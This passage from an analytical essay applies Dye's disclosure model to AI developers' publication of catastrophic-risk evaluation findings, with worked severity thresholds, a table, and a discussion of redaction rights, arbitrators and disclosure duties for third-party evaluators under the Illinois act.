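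The argument requires that published findings are true. The Illinois act helps by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Everyone must also know that there is a finding and that the developer is free to publish it. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops if silence can have an innocent explanation. In his model, a company's managers may have no information, and investors can't tell whether the managers have any.

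An AI developer can have an innocent reason to block a finding, since publishing it might reveal a trade secret or help someone build a weapon. Let q be the chance that a genuine secret prevents publication, regardless of the finding's severity. The developer then blocks all findings above some severity threshold t and publishes those below it unless they involve a secret. If the public understands this, then when nothing is published, it estimates the severity as the average across all hidden findings.

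That average has to equal t. If it were higher, a developer with a finding just above t would do better to publish, and if it were lower, a developer with a finding just below t would do better to block. So the hidden findings below t must fall short of it by as much in total as the hidden findings above t exceed it. Below t, a share q of the findings stay hidden, and they fall short by t/2 on average. Above t, all the findings stay hidden, and they exceed t by (10 − t)/2 on average. This gives

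qt × t/2 = (10 − t) × (10 − t)/2,

or qt² = (10 − t)². Taking square roots of both sides gives

t = 10/(1 + √q).

If a genuine secret forces silence half the time, √q is about 0.707 and the threshold is about 5.9. If it does so a tenth of the time, √q is about 0.316 and the threshold is about 7.6.

| Chance of a genuine secret | Developer blocks findings above | Share of all findings that stay hidden | Share of hidden findings with no genuine secret |
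|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0% | – |
| 10% | 7.6 | 32% | 68% |
| 25% | 6.7 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 5.9 | 71% | 29% |

When genuine secrets are common, a developer with a disastrous finding of 10 can block it and leave the public with an estimate of 5.9. This hurts developers with real secrets and minor problems, because one that can't publish a finding of 1 also gets an estimate of 5.9.

Secrets attached to minor findings protect a bad developer because they keep down the average severity of the hidden findings. If secrets mostly accompany severe findings, for example because a dangerous model is hard to describe without helping criminals, silence should worry the public more and the developer can hide less.

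The public may also draw the wrong conclusion from silence. If it always treats silence as average, developers can block everything above 5. The thresholds in the table therefore apply when the public interprets silence correctly.

### Letting evaluators disclose redactions and refusals

An evaluator can rule out some innocent explanations for silence without revealing any secrets. Suppose that 40 of 90 evaluations end without a result because time ran out, and 5 of the other 50 involve a genuine secret. If the public sees only that there is no finding, half of the 90 have an innocent explanation, and developers block findings above 5.9. If evaluators can say that the developer blocked a finding, the public can set aside the 40 unfinished evaluations. Only a tenth of the remaining 50 have an innocent explanation, so the threshold rises to 7.6.

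By this measure, METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI had the worst of the terms described earlier, because readers could not tell whether a short summary had been censored.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer only a narrow right to redact sensitive information and letting the evaluator say whether any redaction is material to its conclusions, as METR and Redwood could in their Hugging Face report.

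Suppose genuine secrets force silence half the time, and the evaluator can say whether a hidden finding is above or below 5. By the same calculation, applied to each half of the range, the developer blocks findings between 2.9 and 5 and findings above 7.9. It hides as many findings as before, but the public makes smaller mistakes. The public's estimate for a hidden finding of 10 rises from 5.9 to 7.9, and its estimate for a developer with a finding of 1 and a genuine secret falls from 5.9 to 2.9. Careful developers therefore have a reason of their own to accept such terms.

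The public can't tell from either kind of statement whether the secret is genuine. The Illinois act requires the developer to describe and justify its redactions, but a developer that wants to hide a bad finding can call it a trade secret. The state has trouble checking that claim because it too receives the redacted report. Kalkar and colleagues would send the full report to an oversight body. Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

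An arbitrator who can overrule developers helps even if it misses many false claims of secrecy. Suppose a tenth of findings involve a genuine secret, and the arbitrator detects half of the false claims and publishes those findings. The public then has more reason to trust developers who stay silent, so developers try to hide more, and the threshold for hiding a finding falls from 7.6 to 7.0. But because half of these attempts fail, the share of all findings that developers wrongly hide drops from 22% to 13%. A penalty for false claims would also reduce the number of attempts.

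METR can play part of this role because its agreement with Anthropic lets it question a redaction in public. If METR challenged every false claim of secrecy and readers believed it, a blocked finding would have no innocent explanation and unravelling would start again. But METR might let a doubtful redaction pass to protect its access, so readers who saw no complaint could not tell whether the redaction was justified.

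The same problem arises when a developer refuses access. A developer that knows what its logs contain might refuse to hand them over because of what they would show or because sharing them would be a real security risk. If the developer explains a refusal only to the evaluator, the public still can't tell which reason it had.

A duty to disclose would work better than a right to disclose. If every report had to state which requests the developer refused and whether any redaction was material, an evaluator could no longer protect its access by omitting these facts. It would have to lie about them, and a whistleblower or a later investigation could expose the lie. Kalkar and colleagues propose a public statement after every evaluation, with required sections on what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. The Illinois act already requires auditors to describe the information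 they reviewed, but not the information they requested and didn't get.
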